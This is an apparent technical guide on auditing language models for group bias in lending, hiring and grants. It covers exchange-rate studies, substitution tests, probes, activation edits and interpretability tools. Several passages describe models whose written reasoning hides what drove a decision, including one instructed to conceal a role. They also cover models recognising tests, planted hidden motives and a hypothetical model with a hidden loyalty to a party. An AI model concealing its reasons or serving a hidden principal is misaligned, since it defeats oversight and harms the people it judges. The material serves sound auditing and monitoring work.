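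where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the model's choices.

The next step is to see how utility rises with the number of people saved. For each group *X*, the researchers fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of people, *a* measures how much the model responds to numbers, and *b* is the utility of saving one person. They dropped groups that the curve fitted badly. The *exchange rate* between two groups is the number of people from one whose rescue has the same utility as the rescue of one person from the other.

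Suppose that *a* is 0.5 for both Group 1 and Group 2, and that *b* is 1.0 for Group 1 and 0.3 for Group 2. Each outcome's utility has a variance of 0.5. If the choice is between one person from each group, the model saves the person from Group 1 with probability Φ(0.7), or about 76% of the time. To find how many people from Group 2 are worth one from Group 1, we solve

0.5 ln *N* + 0.3 = 1.0,

which gives ln *N* = 1.4 and *N* ≈ 4.1. The exchange rate is about four to one.

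The exchange rate depends heavily on *a*. If *a* were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the model would still save the person from Group 1 about 76% of the time, but the exchange rate would be e²·⁸, or more than 16 to one. So a high exchange rate can mean either that a model strongly favours one group or that it barely responds to the number of people saved. Anyone who reports an exchange rate should also report how often the model chooses each group when the numbers are equal.

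### What the exchange rates showed

Mazeika and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued American lives well below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. The researchers call such results "morally concerning" and note that the model might deny such preferences if asked directly.

These answers were not random. In a broader set of 500 outcomes, fewer than 1% of the triples sampled from the largest models contained a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. The larger the model, the better a single ranking described its choices. Mazeika and colleagues infer that large models have value systems rather than collections of unrelated biases.

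A consistent ranking could, however, reflect differences in wealth between countries. In the test by AlDahoul and colleagues, GPT-4o's preference for helping people from poorer countries mostly disappeared when the two countries were equally rich. Pakistan and the United States also differ in wealth, so a model that had learned that help is scarcer in poor countries would produce a similar ranking of lives saved without any attitude towards Pakistanis or Americans as such.

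### Rewording the question

A critic who reran the released code suspected that the models had misunderstood the question. The original wording doesn't make clear that the people in the option not chosen will die, so a model could read it as a choice between two pieces of news. News that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is simply good. The same news about someone in the United States also means that an American had malaria, which is unusual and might indicate an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the news from Nigeria without valuing Nigerian lives more.

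The critic therefore rewrote each option to also say who would die, so that saving 600 Christians meant 500 Muslims would die, and saving 500 Muslims meant 600 Christians would die. The table shows the value that GPT-4o's choices implied for one life, relative to a Japanese life or an atheist's.

| Group | Original wording | Wording that states who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Japanese | 1 | 1 |
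| American | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Atheist | 1 | 1 |
| Christian | 0.17 | 0.73 |

With the original wording, one Japanese life was worth about six American lives, somewhat fewer than in the paper. With the new wording, it was worth fewer than two. The number of Christian lives equal to one atheist life fell from about 5.9 to 1.4. The order of the groups stayed the same, so the direction of the preference looks more reliable than its size.

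Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that the researchers had deliberately compared states of the world relative to a baseline. He said that stating who dies describes different states, so he wouldn't expect identical utilities. He also argued that the malaria example doesn't apply, because people everywhere get terminal illnesses. In his tests, adding that the patients "would otherwise die" barely changed the exchange rates.

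The critic's objection is still serious for an auditor. If the question is about which news is better, "values Nigerian lives more" is a misleading description of the answer, because the model wasn't choosing whom to save. If the question is about whom the model would save, stating the consequences more clearly shouldn't change the exchange rate from six to two. Either way, the original figure can't be used to estimate how GPT-4o would allocate medicine.

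The name used for a group can affect how a model values its members. In an informal repetition on newer models in late 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other category of immigrant, and "illegal aliens" less than any category except immigration officers. The two phrases describe largely the same people. The answers may have reflected the tone of the words more than the people they describe, so an audit of nationality or religion should try several ordinary names for each group.

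### Allowing a neutral answer

Khan and colleagues suspected that the preferences came partly from forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives from the same countries on two rating scales. The first had four points and no middle, so every answer favoured one country, and the second added a fifth point for "No preference". On the four-point scale, the model ranked some countries above others, much as it had in Mazeika and colleagues' study. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score.

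This shows that GPT-4o will treat the countries equally when it has an easy way to do so. The forced preferences may still be meaningful, because a neutral answer is also the respectable one, and models that state fair principles don't always follow them when they decide. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

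Which version matters depends on the decision. A bank can approve two equally good loan applications, so it effectively has a neutral option, but a hospital with one free bed or an employer with one vacancy doesn't. In those cases even a slight preference can decide the outcome, unless the institution breaks ties by lottery.

The order of the options also complicates forced choices. A model that favours neither group may answer "A" every time. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, which turns this habit into a 50% preference for each outcome. Mazeika defends the method by arguing that always picking "A" indicates indifference when the model has no option to state it. That is reasonable if the model picks "A" every time, but a strong habit with exceptions can hide a real preference, as it can in comparisons of job candidates.

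### Letting the model reason

In the same exchange with the critic, Mazeika said new results showed that exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering. He compared answers given without and with reasoning to people's quick and considered judgements. He accepted that a model has no single utility function, but maintained that the quick preferences are still real.

That would make many of the published ratios irrelevant to systems that reason through each case. But reasoning doesn't reliably remove disparities between groups. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, a racial gap returned despite the reasoning once the prompt became more selective. A company may also switch reasoning off to save time or money. The auditor should use the same reasoning setting as the deployed system.

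### Whether the preferences affect behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether utilities predict more than A-or-B answers by asking open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But the questions were still hypothetical, and the models had no task to carry out.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a stricter test. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Some outcomes were lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species, and others were political policies. The fitted rankings predicted 98.6% of new choices between religions and 93.4% of those between countries. Ackerman reports in a summary, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, that models rated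 people from sub-Saharan Africa well above Western Europeans, and Muslims and atheists well above Christians. The ordering found in GPT-4o has thus persisted in models from 2026.

Each model then entered an imaginary competition with a persuasive essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure, or a translation from Chinese. The prompt stated that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a certain nationality. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged which piece was better, without seeing the promised outcome. If the preferences motivated the model, the pieces written for top-third outcomes should have won more often.

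| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Favoured outcome or disfavoured outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make the greatest possible effort or not | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result comes from 8,400 pairs of texts, and its 95% interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so it is compatible with no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage for the favoured outcome, and a larger gap between the two outcomes in the model's ranking did not produce one. Telling the models to try harder improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to do better and the judges could detect the improvement. Zhou and Ackerman also let the models reason on the essays, but this made no difference.

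One objection is that the models may have realised that no sponsor existed. Ackerman replies that the models did worse work when the promised outcome was harmful, such as research on biological weapons, and that their written reasoning rarely expressed doubt about the competition. The worse work shows that the models didn't ignore the sponsor's promise. It is weaker evidence that they believed it, because developers train models to avoid helping with anything that mentions such weapons, so a model could react to the words alone.

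Politics may be a partial exception. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* mentions that favoured outcomes won more often among the pairs with the largest gaps in utility. All of that effect came from political policies, and models seemed to do worse work for policies they disliked rather than better work for those they liked. This is one point on a graph, picked out after the fact, but it suggests that a test of whether models work equally well for opposing campaigns should include policies the model ranks near the bottom.

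The main limitation for an audit of group bias is that this experiment varied the religion of strangers whom a sponsor might save, rather than the client's. A model whose work is unaffected by what happens to those Christians or Muslims could still write a worse essay for a Christian client. Zhou and Ackerman's result gives reason not to infer poor work from exchange rates, but an audit would still need to vary the client's religion and compare the quality of the work.

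Advice is more closely tied to stated preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models, whose names they withheld. They asked each model which entity had the more positive impact on the world, for every pair among 72 entities. In separate requests, a simulated user who had won $1,000 asked which of two entities to donate it to. The rankings from the two tasks were almost identical, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

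This is not very surprising, because "which does more good?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The refusals are more informative. When the prompt did not push the models to answer, all five refused more often if the choice involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. When three of the models refused to advise on the entities they ranked highest, they nearly always told users that the decision was personal. For the entities they ranked lowest, they gave that reason only 51% to 61% of the time, and often said instead that they had to stay neutral.

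Slama and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't establish a cause. Controversy might explain both an organisation's low rank and the refusals. They also tested only one type of entity and didn't disclose which, so the study is not direct evidence about religions, countries or parties. It does suggest an easy check, which is to ask a model for help donating to comparable Christian, Muslim and secular charities and count the refusals for each.

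Preferences had much less effect on the quality of work. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that a correct answer would earn a donation for a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked the entity highly, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least favoured entities to 89.5% for the most favoured. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that used tools, but they tested only ten entities per model on these and warn that they could have missed a small effect. They also note that they did not directly measure whether models underperform on purpose.

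Results from games are similar. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' choices in the final round of several games with predictions based on their answers to preference questions. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would earn for themselves. The accuracy of predictions about the partner's earnings varied by game and model.

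Two studies of GPT-4o allow a rough comparison for nationality. In one, the model's choices implied exchange rates of ten to one or more between some countries. In the other, Huijzer and Chen tested it on 70 kinds of decision, and its chance of approving Turkish, Moroccan or Dutch people was within about one percentage point of its chance of approving European-Americans. The studies used different nationalities, and some of the 70 decisions were easy. Still, someone relying on the exchange rates would probably have predicted much larger gaps.

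### Combining these probes with a substitution test

A lender that wants to know whether its model treats applicants of different religions and nationalities alike should still rely mainly on the substitution test, because that test uses the lender's own decision. The lender can use the other probes to help choose what the substitution test covers.

Role-play can suggest which stereotypes to test for. If the model, playing a series of Muslim customers, always turns down loans that charge interest, the auditor should check whether it also steers real Muslim applicants away from ordinary loans. The auditor would do this by changing the religion in a customer's file and recording which products the model offers. Role-play exaggerates, but that doesn't matter here because the substitution test will show whether the stereotype affects customers.

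Varying the user's identity is worth adding to the lender's audit only if the model receives information about its users. A loan officer's name often appears in an e-mail signature, and some assistants store details from earlier conversations.

Forced choices can reduce the number of comparisons an auditor needs to run. With twenty nationalities, comparing each with the lender's home nationality took about 3,700 loan files to detect a two-point gap, because the auditor had to correct for 19 tests. If the auditor uses a forced-choice ranking to pick one nationality in advance, a single planned comparison needs only about 1,960 files. The smaller sample doesn't help if the ranking is unrelated to lending, so the auditor should also run the overall test of whether nationality matters.

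If the forced choices show a strong preference but the substitution test rules out a gap of more than a point or two, the lender can rely on the substitution test for its loans. It shouldn't assume that result holds for a different task, especially one that involves giving advice or choosing between two people for a single place. For such a task, the auditor should build the forced choice from real files, state what happens to the person not chosen, present each pair in both orders, and allow a tie only if the institution does.

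## Reading the model's reasoning and internal activity

If a substitution test shows that a lender's model treats Muslims and Christians differently when their finances are the same, the lender will want to know why. An auditor could start with the reasoning that many models write out before they decide, but it may leave out the detail that changed the decision. An *unverbalised bias* is an influence on the decision that the model's written reasoning does not mention. To find one, an auditor needs other evidence, from substitution tests or from the numbers inside the model.

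### Searching for what the reasoning omits

*Biases in the Blind Spot*, by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, describes an automated search for biases, so the auditor doesn't need a list of suspected ones. The researchers applied it to seven models on three tasks, using 1,336 hiring cases, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

For each task, the program sorts the cases into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 cases, without seeing any decisions, and suggests details that might matter, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing. It also writes instructions for adding each detail to a case and removing it. Another model follows the instructions to produce matched pairs, and a third judges whether each pair isolates the detail. This check removed 235 of 556 suggestions. One rejected suggestion compared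 elite universities with community colleges, but the edits often changed the degree too.

The program then reads the tested model's reasoning on the original files and drops any detail that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of them. It sends the remaining pairs to the model in growing batches and applies McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of details. It also checks the reasoning in every pair where the decision changed, and drops the detail if the model cites it in more than 30% of those pairs. Merely repeating the applicant's religion doesn't count as citing it, but calling it irrelevant does. To save money, the program stops testing a detail once the evidence is very strong or a significant result has become very unlikely.

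The researchers tested the method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain applicants. They told it to keep 40 of these biases out of its reasoning and to state another 40 openly. The program detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases, identifying the direction of each correctly, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

### What the search found on religion and language

The program reported 52 unverbalised biases at a total cost of about $5,000. All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial ones favoured minorities. Only 67% of the reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, which is strange for results that passed a corrected significance test. Perhaps the intervals don't account for the pairing.

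The researchers found unverbalised religious bias only in Claude Sonnet 4, which approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for applicants from the majority religion. They also used GPT-3.5 to revisit earlier work on anti-Muslim bias, this time with loan decisions. The table shows the significant results from both tests.

| Model | Favoured group | Compared with | Cue | Gap in approvals | Religion cited when the decision changed |
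|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religions | Majority religion | Stated | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | Muslim | Jewish | Stated | 5.7 | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Muslim | Buddhist | Stated | 4.2 | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Muslim | Christian | Name | 3.5 | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Muslim | Hindu | Name | 3.0 | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 | Buddhist | Muslim | Name | 3.2 | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | Buddhist | Hindu | Name | 4.8 | 4% |
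| GPT-3.5 | Buddhist | Christian | Name | 4.6 | 3% |

GPT-3.5 favoured Muslims over Buddhists when the file included the person's religion, but the preference reversed when only the name suggested it, perhaps because names also signal ethnicity. The Claude result combines several religions, and some of the files were odd, such as one that gave Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation. Still, these are the closest thing to finished substitution tests of religion in lending, though newer models have replaced both models in the table.

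For the other six models in the main study, the program dropped religion because their reasoning cited it too often, so the study reports no effect sizes for them. An auditor looking for discrimination should measure these cases too, because an openly stated bias harms the applicant just as much. A further test on Gemma 2 9B found no significant religious bias. But its estimates for Christian applicants ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 points below those for others, so the test could easily have missed a gap as large as Claude's.

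Language had effects of a similar size. Proficient English raised loan approvals by 4.8 points in Gemma 3 27B, 3.5 in Gemma 3 12B and 2.1 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A formal tone raised them by 4.4 and 3.3 points in the two Gemma models. The closest result on nationality itself is that GPT-3.5 approved Latin American applicants 4.0 points more often than Indian ones when the researchers ran the test in Arabic. The program did not test applicants' party membership.

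### Interpreting a low mention rate

Claude cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs in which its decision changed. This suggests that its reasoning usually left out the real cause, although some decisions changed by chance, with no religious influence to mention.

A rough calculation, which is not in the study, shows how much this matters. A gap of 3.7 points over 2,500 pairs means that *b* − *c*, the difference between the numbers of changes in each direction, is about 92. The published p-value corresponds to a *z* of about 4.9. Rearranging McNemar's formula gives

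*b* + *c* = ((*b* − *c*)/*z*)² = (92/4.9)² ≈ 350.

So about 221 of the 350 changed decisions favoured minority religions, and 129 favoured the majority. If chance changes decisions equally often in both directions, it could account for 258 of them (129 in each direction), leaving only 92, or 26%, due to religion. A model that cited religion every time it affected a decision could therefore stay below the 30% threshold, and the program would report an unverbalised bias.

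Claude's 12.4% is about 43 pairs, fewer than half of the 92. Its reasoning seems to have omitted religion in many cases where religion changed the decision, but the 30% threshold alone can't establish this. An auditor should compare the mention rate with (*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*), which estimates the minimum share of the changes that identity caused.

### Neutral reasons for biased decisions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* gives less ambiguous evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit the influence of identity. In a hiring test by Karvonen and Marks, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out its reasoning and interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often than White and male ones. The decision changed with the candidate's race or gender for 63 résumés, but the reasoning never acknowledged either as a factor. The gap is too large for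 chance to explain all 63 changes, so identity must have decided some of them. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave only neutral justifications when their decisions were biased.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning is more informative when a model needs the steps to reach an answer, as in a hard maths problem. Most résumés contain reasons to accept and reasons to reject the applicant, so a model can justify either decision. In one pair of loan applications from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude treated a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

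A model's mention of a group doesn't prove that the group affected its decision. GPT-4.1 cited one race-related detail in 6% of its original answers, while Grok 4.1 Fast cited it in 67.5%. But Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant to lending. An auditor who searched for such mentions would flag the model that made them more often, even if the other model was more biased.

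An instruction can also remove the evidence from a model's reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to answer political questions as a Republican, which raised its rate of agreement by 19 points. The role appeared in its reasoning 18% of the time. When they also told it to hide the role, the mentions stopped, but agreement still rose by 23 points. This test varied the politics of the model's role rather than the politics of an applicant, but a lender's prompt could suppress mentions of religion in the same way.

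Models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings make it riskier to rely on written reasoning as a record of how a model decides, though neither is about group bias.

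### What a probe can detect

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 layers produces 4,096 numbers per token. Each list is a vector, which represents a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something from the activations, such as an author's party. The tester collects activations from texts with known authors and finds the weights *w* and constant *k* for which the score

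*w* · *v* + *k*

best separates the two parties, where *v* is a text's activation vector. The weights define a direction in the space, and the score increases as the activations move along it.

Tam trained probes on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. On tweets not used to train it, the probe at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 93.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it answered correctly only 64.4% of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable, partly because many tweets have no political content, but the model's activations contain more information about party than its answers show.

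A successful probe shows that this information is present, but not that the model uses it to make decisions. A lender's model might track an applicant's citizenship to mention in a letter, while its loan decisions depend only on income and debt. A probe would find citizenship in the activations whether or not the decisions depended on it. If the file states the applicant's citizenship, finding it inside the model shows little more than that the model read the file.

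Political position seems easy to locate in several open-weight models. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) found left, centre and right in roughly that order along one main direction in models from the Llama and Qwen families. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) found the strongest political signal in the middle layers of two other models. But the best probe in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), which was 90% accurate, used activity at layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, close to the end, so an auditor should search all the layers. Like Tam's, these probes detect the politics of a text or an opinion, not of an applicant.

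### Editing a group direction

A *group direction* is a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks group membership. A tester can remove the information along that direction and rerun the cases to find out whether decisions depend on it. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender.

They ran the short decision templates by Tamkin and colleagues through each model and averaged the activations for each group, giving *r*₁ and *r*₂ at every layer. Some activations vary much more than others, so they divided each entry of the difference by that entry's standard deviation, σ:

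*d* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/σ.

(They added a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) Dividing *d* by its own length gives the direction *u*, which has length 1. The midpoint between the two groups along *u* is

*b* = (*r*₁ · *u* + *r*₂ · *u*)/2.

For any new activation vector *v*, the product *v* · *u* measures how far *v* lies along the direction. The edit moves it to the midpoint and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged:

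*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

Karvonen and Marks applied this edit to every token at every layer, for race and gender together.

For example, suppose a model has only two activations, which average (7, 5) for Muslim applicants and (1, 1) for Christian ones, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The difference between the averages is (6, 4), which becomes (3, 4) after dividing by the standard deviations. Its length is 5, so *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 8.2 and 1.4 along this direction, so the midpoint *b* is 4.8.

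Suppose the Muslim version of a loan file produces *v* = (7, 7). Then *v* · *u* = 9.8, which is 5 above the midpoint, and

*v*′ = (7, 7) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 3).

The Christian version produces (1, −1), which lies at −0.2, or 5 below the midpoint. The edit moves it to (4, 3) as well, so the later layers can no longer treat the two versions differently.

The edit removes one strong trace of the group but may leave others, because real pairs seldom differ along only one direction. In this example, the edit moves the group averages to (4.96, 2.28) and (3.04, 3.72), so a new probe could still separate the groups. The averages still differ because scaling by σ tilts *u* away from the line between the original averages.

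Setting *v* · *u* to zero would be simpler than moving it to the midpoint. In early trials, zeroing worked for Mistral Small and Gemma 2 27B, but it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero may be far from the values a model normally produces, and in the example it does not fall between the two group averages.

### What the edit achieved

With realistic company descriptions, the four open-weight models had racial gaps of up to 11 points. (The 12-point gap described earlier came from the wider set of models, some of which Karvonen and Marks could not edit.) The edit reduced every gap to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1. It worked on real résumés even though the group directions came from Tamkin's short templates.

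The edit also worked when the models had to infer race from a college. Karvonen and Marks removed names from the résumés and added membership of the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and editing the race direction removed most of the gap. Karvonen and Marks had built that direction without using any colleges, which suggests that the models were responding to race rather than to prestige or location.

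The edit did little damage to the models' general abilities. On a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

### What a removal test proves

If removing a direction closes the gap between groups, something along that direction was contributing to the gap. This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the tester changed the model's activity and observed the effect on its decisions. It doesn't prove that the group itself was the cause, because a direction built from Muslim and Christian names may also track ethnicity, class or how common the names are. An auditor could build the direction from stated religion instead of names and check whether removing it also closes a gap that names produce.

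A gap can also shrink because the edit has made the model worse at judging applicants. To rule this out, the auditor should make edits of the same size in several random directions and confirm that the gap remains. The auditor should also check that the edited model still rates a file lower when a required qualification is missing.

If the gap remains after the edit, the model may still be using group identity in some other way. When Tam removed the party direction, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally but completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative argument. Completions about repealing Obamacare still leaned left. The model may represent party along several directions, or later layers may recover it from other information.

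Strengthening a direction is weaker evidence than removing it, because it shows what the model can do after a large push, and an ordinary loan file may never move the activations that far. When Tam pushed the activations towards one party, the model gave opposite opinions on health care and invented quotations from real politicians. Its recommendations for where to live also changed, from cities such as Portland and Denver to cities such as Tulsa and Omaha, but its advice on cars and home energy did not. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes steering with internal features as "controlled damage" to the model. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Llama more often failed to give valid answers in other languages when it was steered with directions from English text.

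No published study appears to have used a removal test on decisions about an affected person's religion, nationality or party. Nationality would be the hardest to test, because a single direction separates only two groups, while the averages for twenty nationalities can differ along up to 19 directions. Removing all of them would risk more damage to the model. A lender that needs its model to retain information about applicants' nationality could use the edited version to diagnose a bias and still deploy the original with a different remedy.

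### Feature dictionaries and religion

Probes and removal tests require the auditor to choose a group in advance. A *feature dictionary* splits activations into many smaller parts that the auditor can then examine. Researchers build one with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a long list:

*v* ≈ *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + …,

where each feature *f* is a direction, each *a* is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero.

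Tam's dictionary had 32,768 features, and at most 64 could be active at once. Five of the ten features that best predicted party at layer 18 responded to recognisable political themes. One responded to attacks on the government over taxes, immigration and censorship, and another to voting rights. The 30 tweets that most activated the first were all Republican, and the 30 that most activated the second were all Democratic. So the party direction in this model seems to consist largely of topics, and removing it might not affect a penalty for the words "Republican county treasurer" on a CV.

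*Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs* (Simbeck and Mahran, 2025), the main study on religion, gave five small models sentences such as "This is a church" and recorded the 20 most active features for each sentence. It counted how many of each religion's features also responded to sentences about terrorism and extremism. Islam had the largest overlap in all five models. In Gemma 2 2B, 45 of Islam's features overlapped, compared with 36 or 37 each for Christianity, Judaism, Buddhism and Hinduism.

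In Llama 3.1 8B, however, Islam's lead was only 12 features to 11. The figures for Gemma 2 9B can't all be right as described, because they show Islam sharing 22 features with terrorism while all five religions together activated only 18. Results were less consistent on a second measure, the share of crime-related words in the texts that most strongly activated each religion's features. Simbeck and Mahran found that this share was highest for Islam in the three Gemma models, but for Hinduism in GPT-2 and Llama.

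These associations are a reason to test a model's decisions, but auditors can't use them to predict the results. In the loan tests of GPT-3.5, every significant gap between Muslims and Christians or Jews favoured the Muslims, even though GPT models have a long record of associating Islam with violence. To test whether the association affects decisions, an auditor could suppress the features that Islam shares with terrorism while a model decides matched loan applications, then check whether approvals change for Muslims but not for Christians.

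### Turning activity into text

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The tester inserts the activations into a prompt and asks, for example, "Does the model represent this applicant as foreign?"

The oracle might answer from its own knowledge instead. Given activations for an applicant called Fatima, it could detect the name and reply "Muslim", even if the tested model had made no such inference. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that such tools often reflect the describing model's knowledge rather than the tested model's activations. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), further training can also cause the opposite error, in which an oracle fails to report particular concepts that are present.

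An oracle's answer comes without a measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence, using models trained to keep a secret word. When the tester could list the possible answers, scoring each one directly gave the best accuracy and the most useful confidence estimates. This method suits a group audit because the auditor can list "Christian", "Muslim", "Hindu" and "no religion" in advance.

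A *natural language autoencoder* describes a model's internal activations in words without being given a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector and another to rebuild the vector from the description alone. A description scores higher when the rebuilt vector is closer to the original. The descriptions can reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the model being studied could infer them from context.

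In their most relevant case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. One request mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They traced the behaviour to faulty training data that paired English translations of prompts with untranslated replies. The case involved no decision about a person, but the tool helped the researchers find out why the model had inferred something close to the user's nationality from weak cues.

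These descriptions can also be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often get details wrong but stay close to the right theme, for example by naming a king from the right dynasty who does not appear in the text. That would be a serious weakness in a group audit, which may depend on the difference between related terms such as "Arab" and "Muslim". Descriptions can be false even when the reconstruction score is good. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder that started its training from implausible descriptions. It rebuilt activations almost as accurately as normal autoencoders did, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible.

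Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods. It also reports a trial in which automated auditors investigated a model in which researchers had planted a hidden motive. The auditors identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it, so they failed in most attempts even with the tool.

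The tool may be more useful for detecting when a model recognizes a test. Its descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test in 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. An auditor could compare invented loan applications with real ones in the same way. The tool generates hundreds of tokens about each activation vector, so using it on every token of a large audit would take too much computation.

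An auditor can usually see an applicant's religion in the file. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a monitor with access to activations can outperform one that reads just the transcript only when the activations contain something that the text does not. A description of the activations that just reports "the applicant is Muslim" therefore adds nothing. A description that reports "the applicant's religion makes default more likely" would be worth testing, either by removing the religion direction from the activations or by changing the religion in matched files.

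Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses production monitors built on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The methods are also changing quickly. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved way to read out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers, and ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. For now, an auditor can use these tools to decide what to test, but should not clear a model based on their output.

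### Auditing without the weights

Outside auditors, and lenders that rent a commercial model, often can't use these internal methods because they have no access to the model's weights or activations. They could test an open-weight model instead, but the results may not apply to the commercial model, because associations with religion and the effects of editing differ between models.

The method in *Biases in the Blind Spot* needs only the model's answers and reasoning, so it works on many commercial models. If a company shows only a summary of the reasoning, the summary may omit details that were in the original.

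A developer could also run a removal test for the auditor. The auditor would supply matched loan files without saying which gap they were meant to reveal, along with separate examples for building the group direction. The developer would return the model's decision on every file with no edit, with the group direction removed, and with several random directions removed. The auditor could check that the developer had used the right model by sending the same files to the public service and comparing its approval rates with those of the unedited model.

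## Telling a hidden loyalty from a surface bias

Suppose a city council uses a model to assess applications for community grants. In a substitution test, the model approves 56% of applications from officials of Party A and 50% of otherwise identical ones from officials of Party B. The test is large enough to rule out chance, but it doesn't show why the model favours Party A. The reason matters because a surface bias may affect only some decisions, while a model with a hidden loyalty might also weaken Party B's software or pass on its plans.

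### Three explanations of one gap

One possible explanation is a learned association. If the model's training text often mentioned Party B in reports of misused funds, the party's name could lower any judgement that depends on honesty. Another is a stable preference, which would lead the model to give Party A's members the better outcome in every decision. A third is a disposition to serve a principal, such as Party A's leadership. The model would then favour members only when that helped the leaders, and would work against a member who challenged them.

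An auditor can change one part of the test at a time and see what happens to the gap.

| Change to the test | Learned association | Stable preference about a group | Disposition to serve a principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different task | Gap varies and may reverse | Party A's members still get the better outcome | Gap appears where the leaders stand to gain |
| Party A replaced by a similar party | Gap mostly remains | Gap shrinks or disappears | Gap disappears, or reverses if the two parties are rivals |
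| Same party label, but nothing at stake for the leaders | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap disappears |
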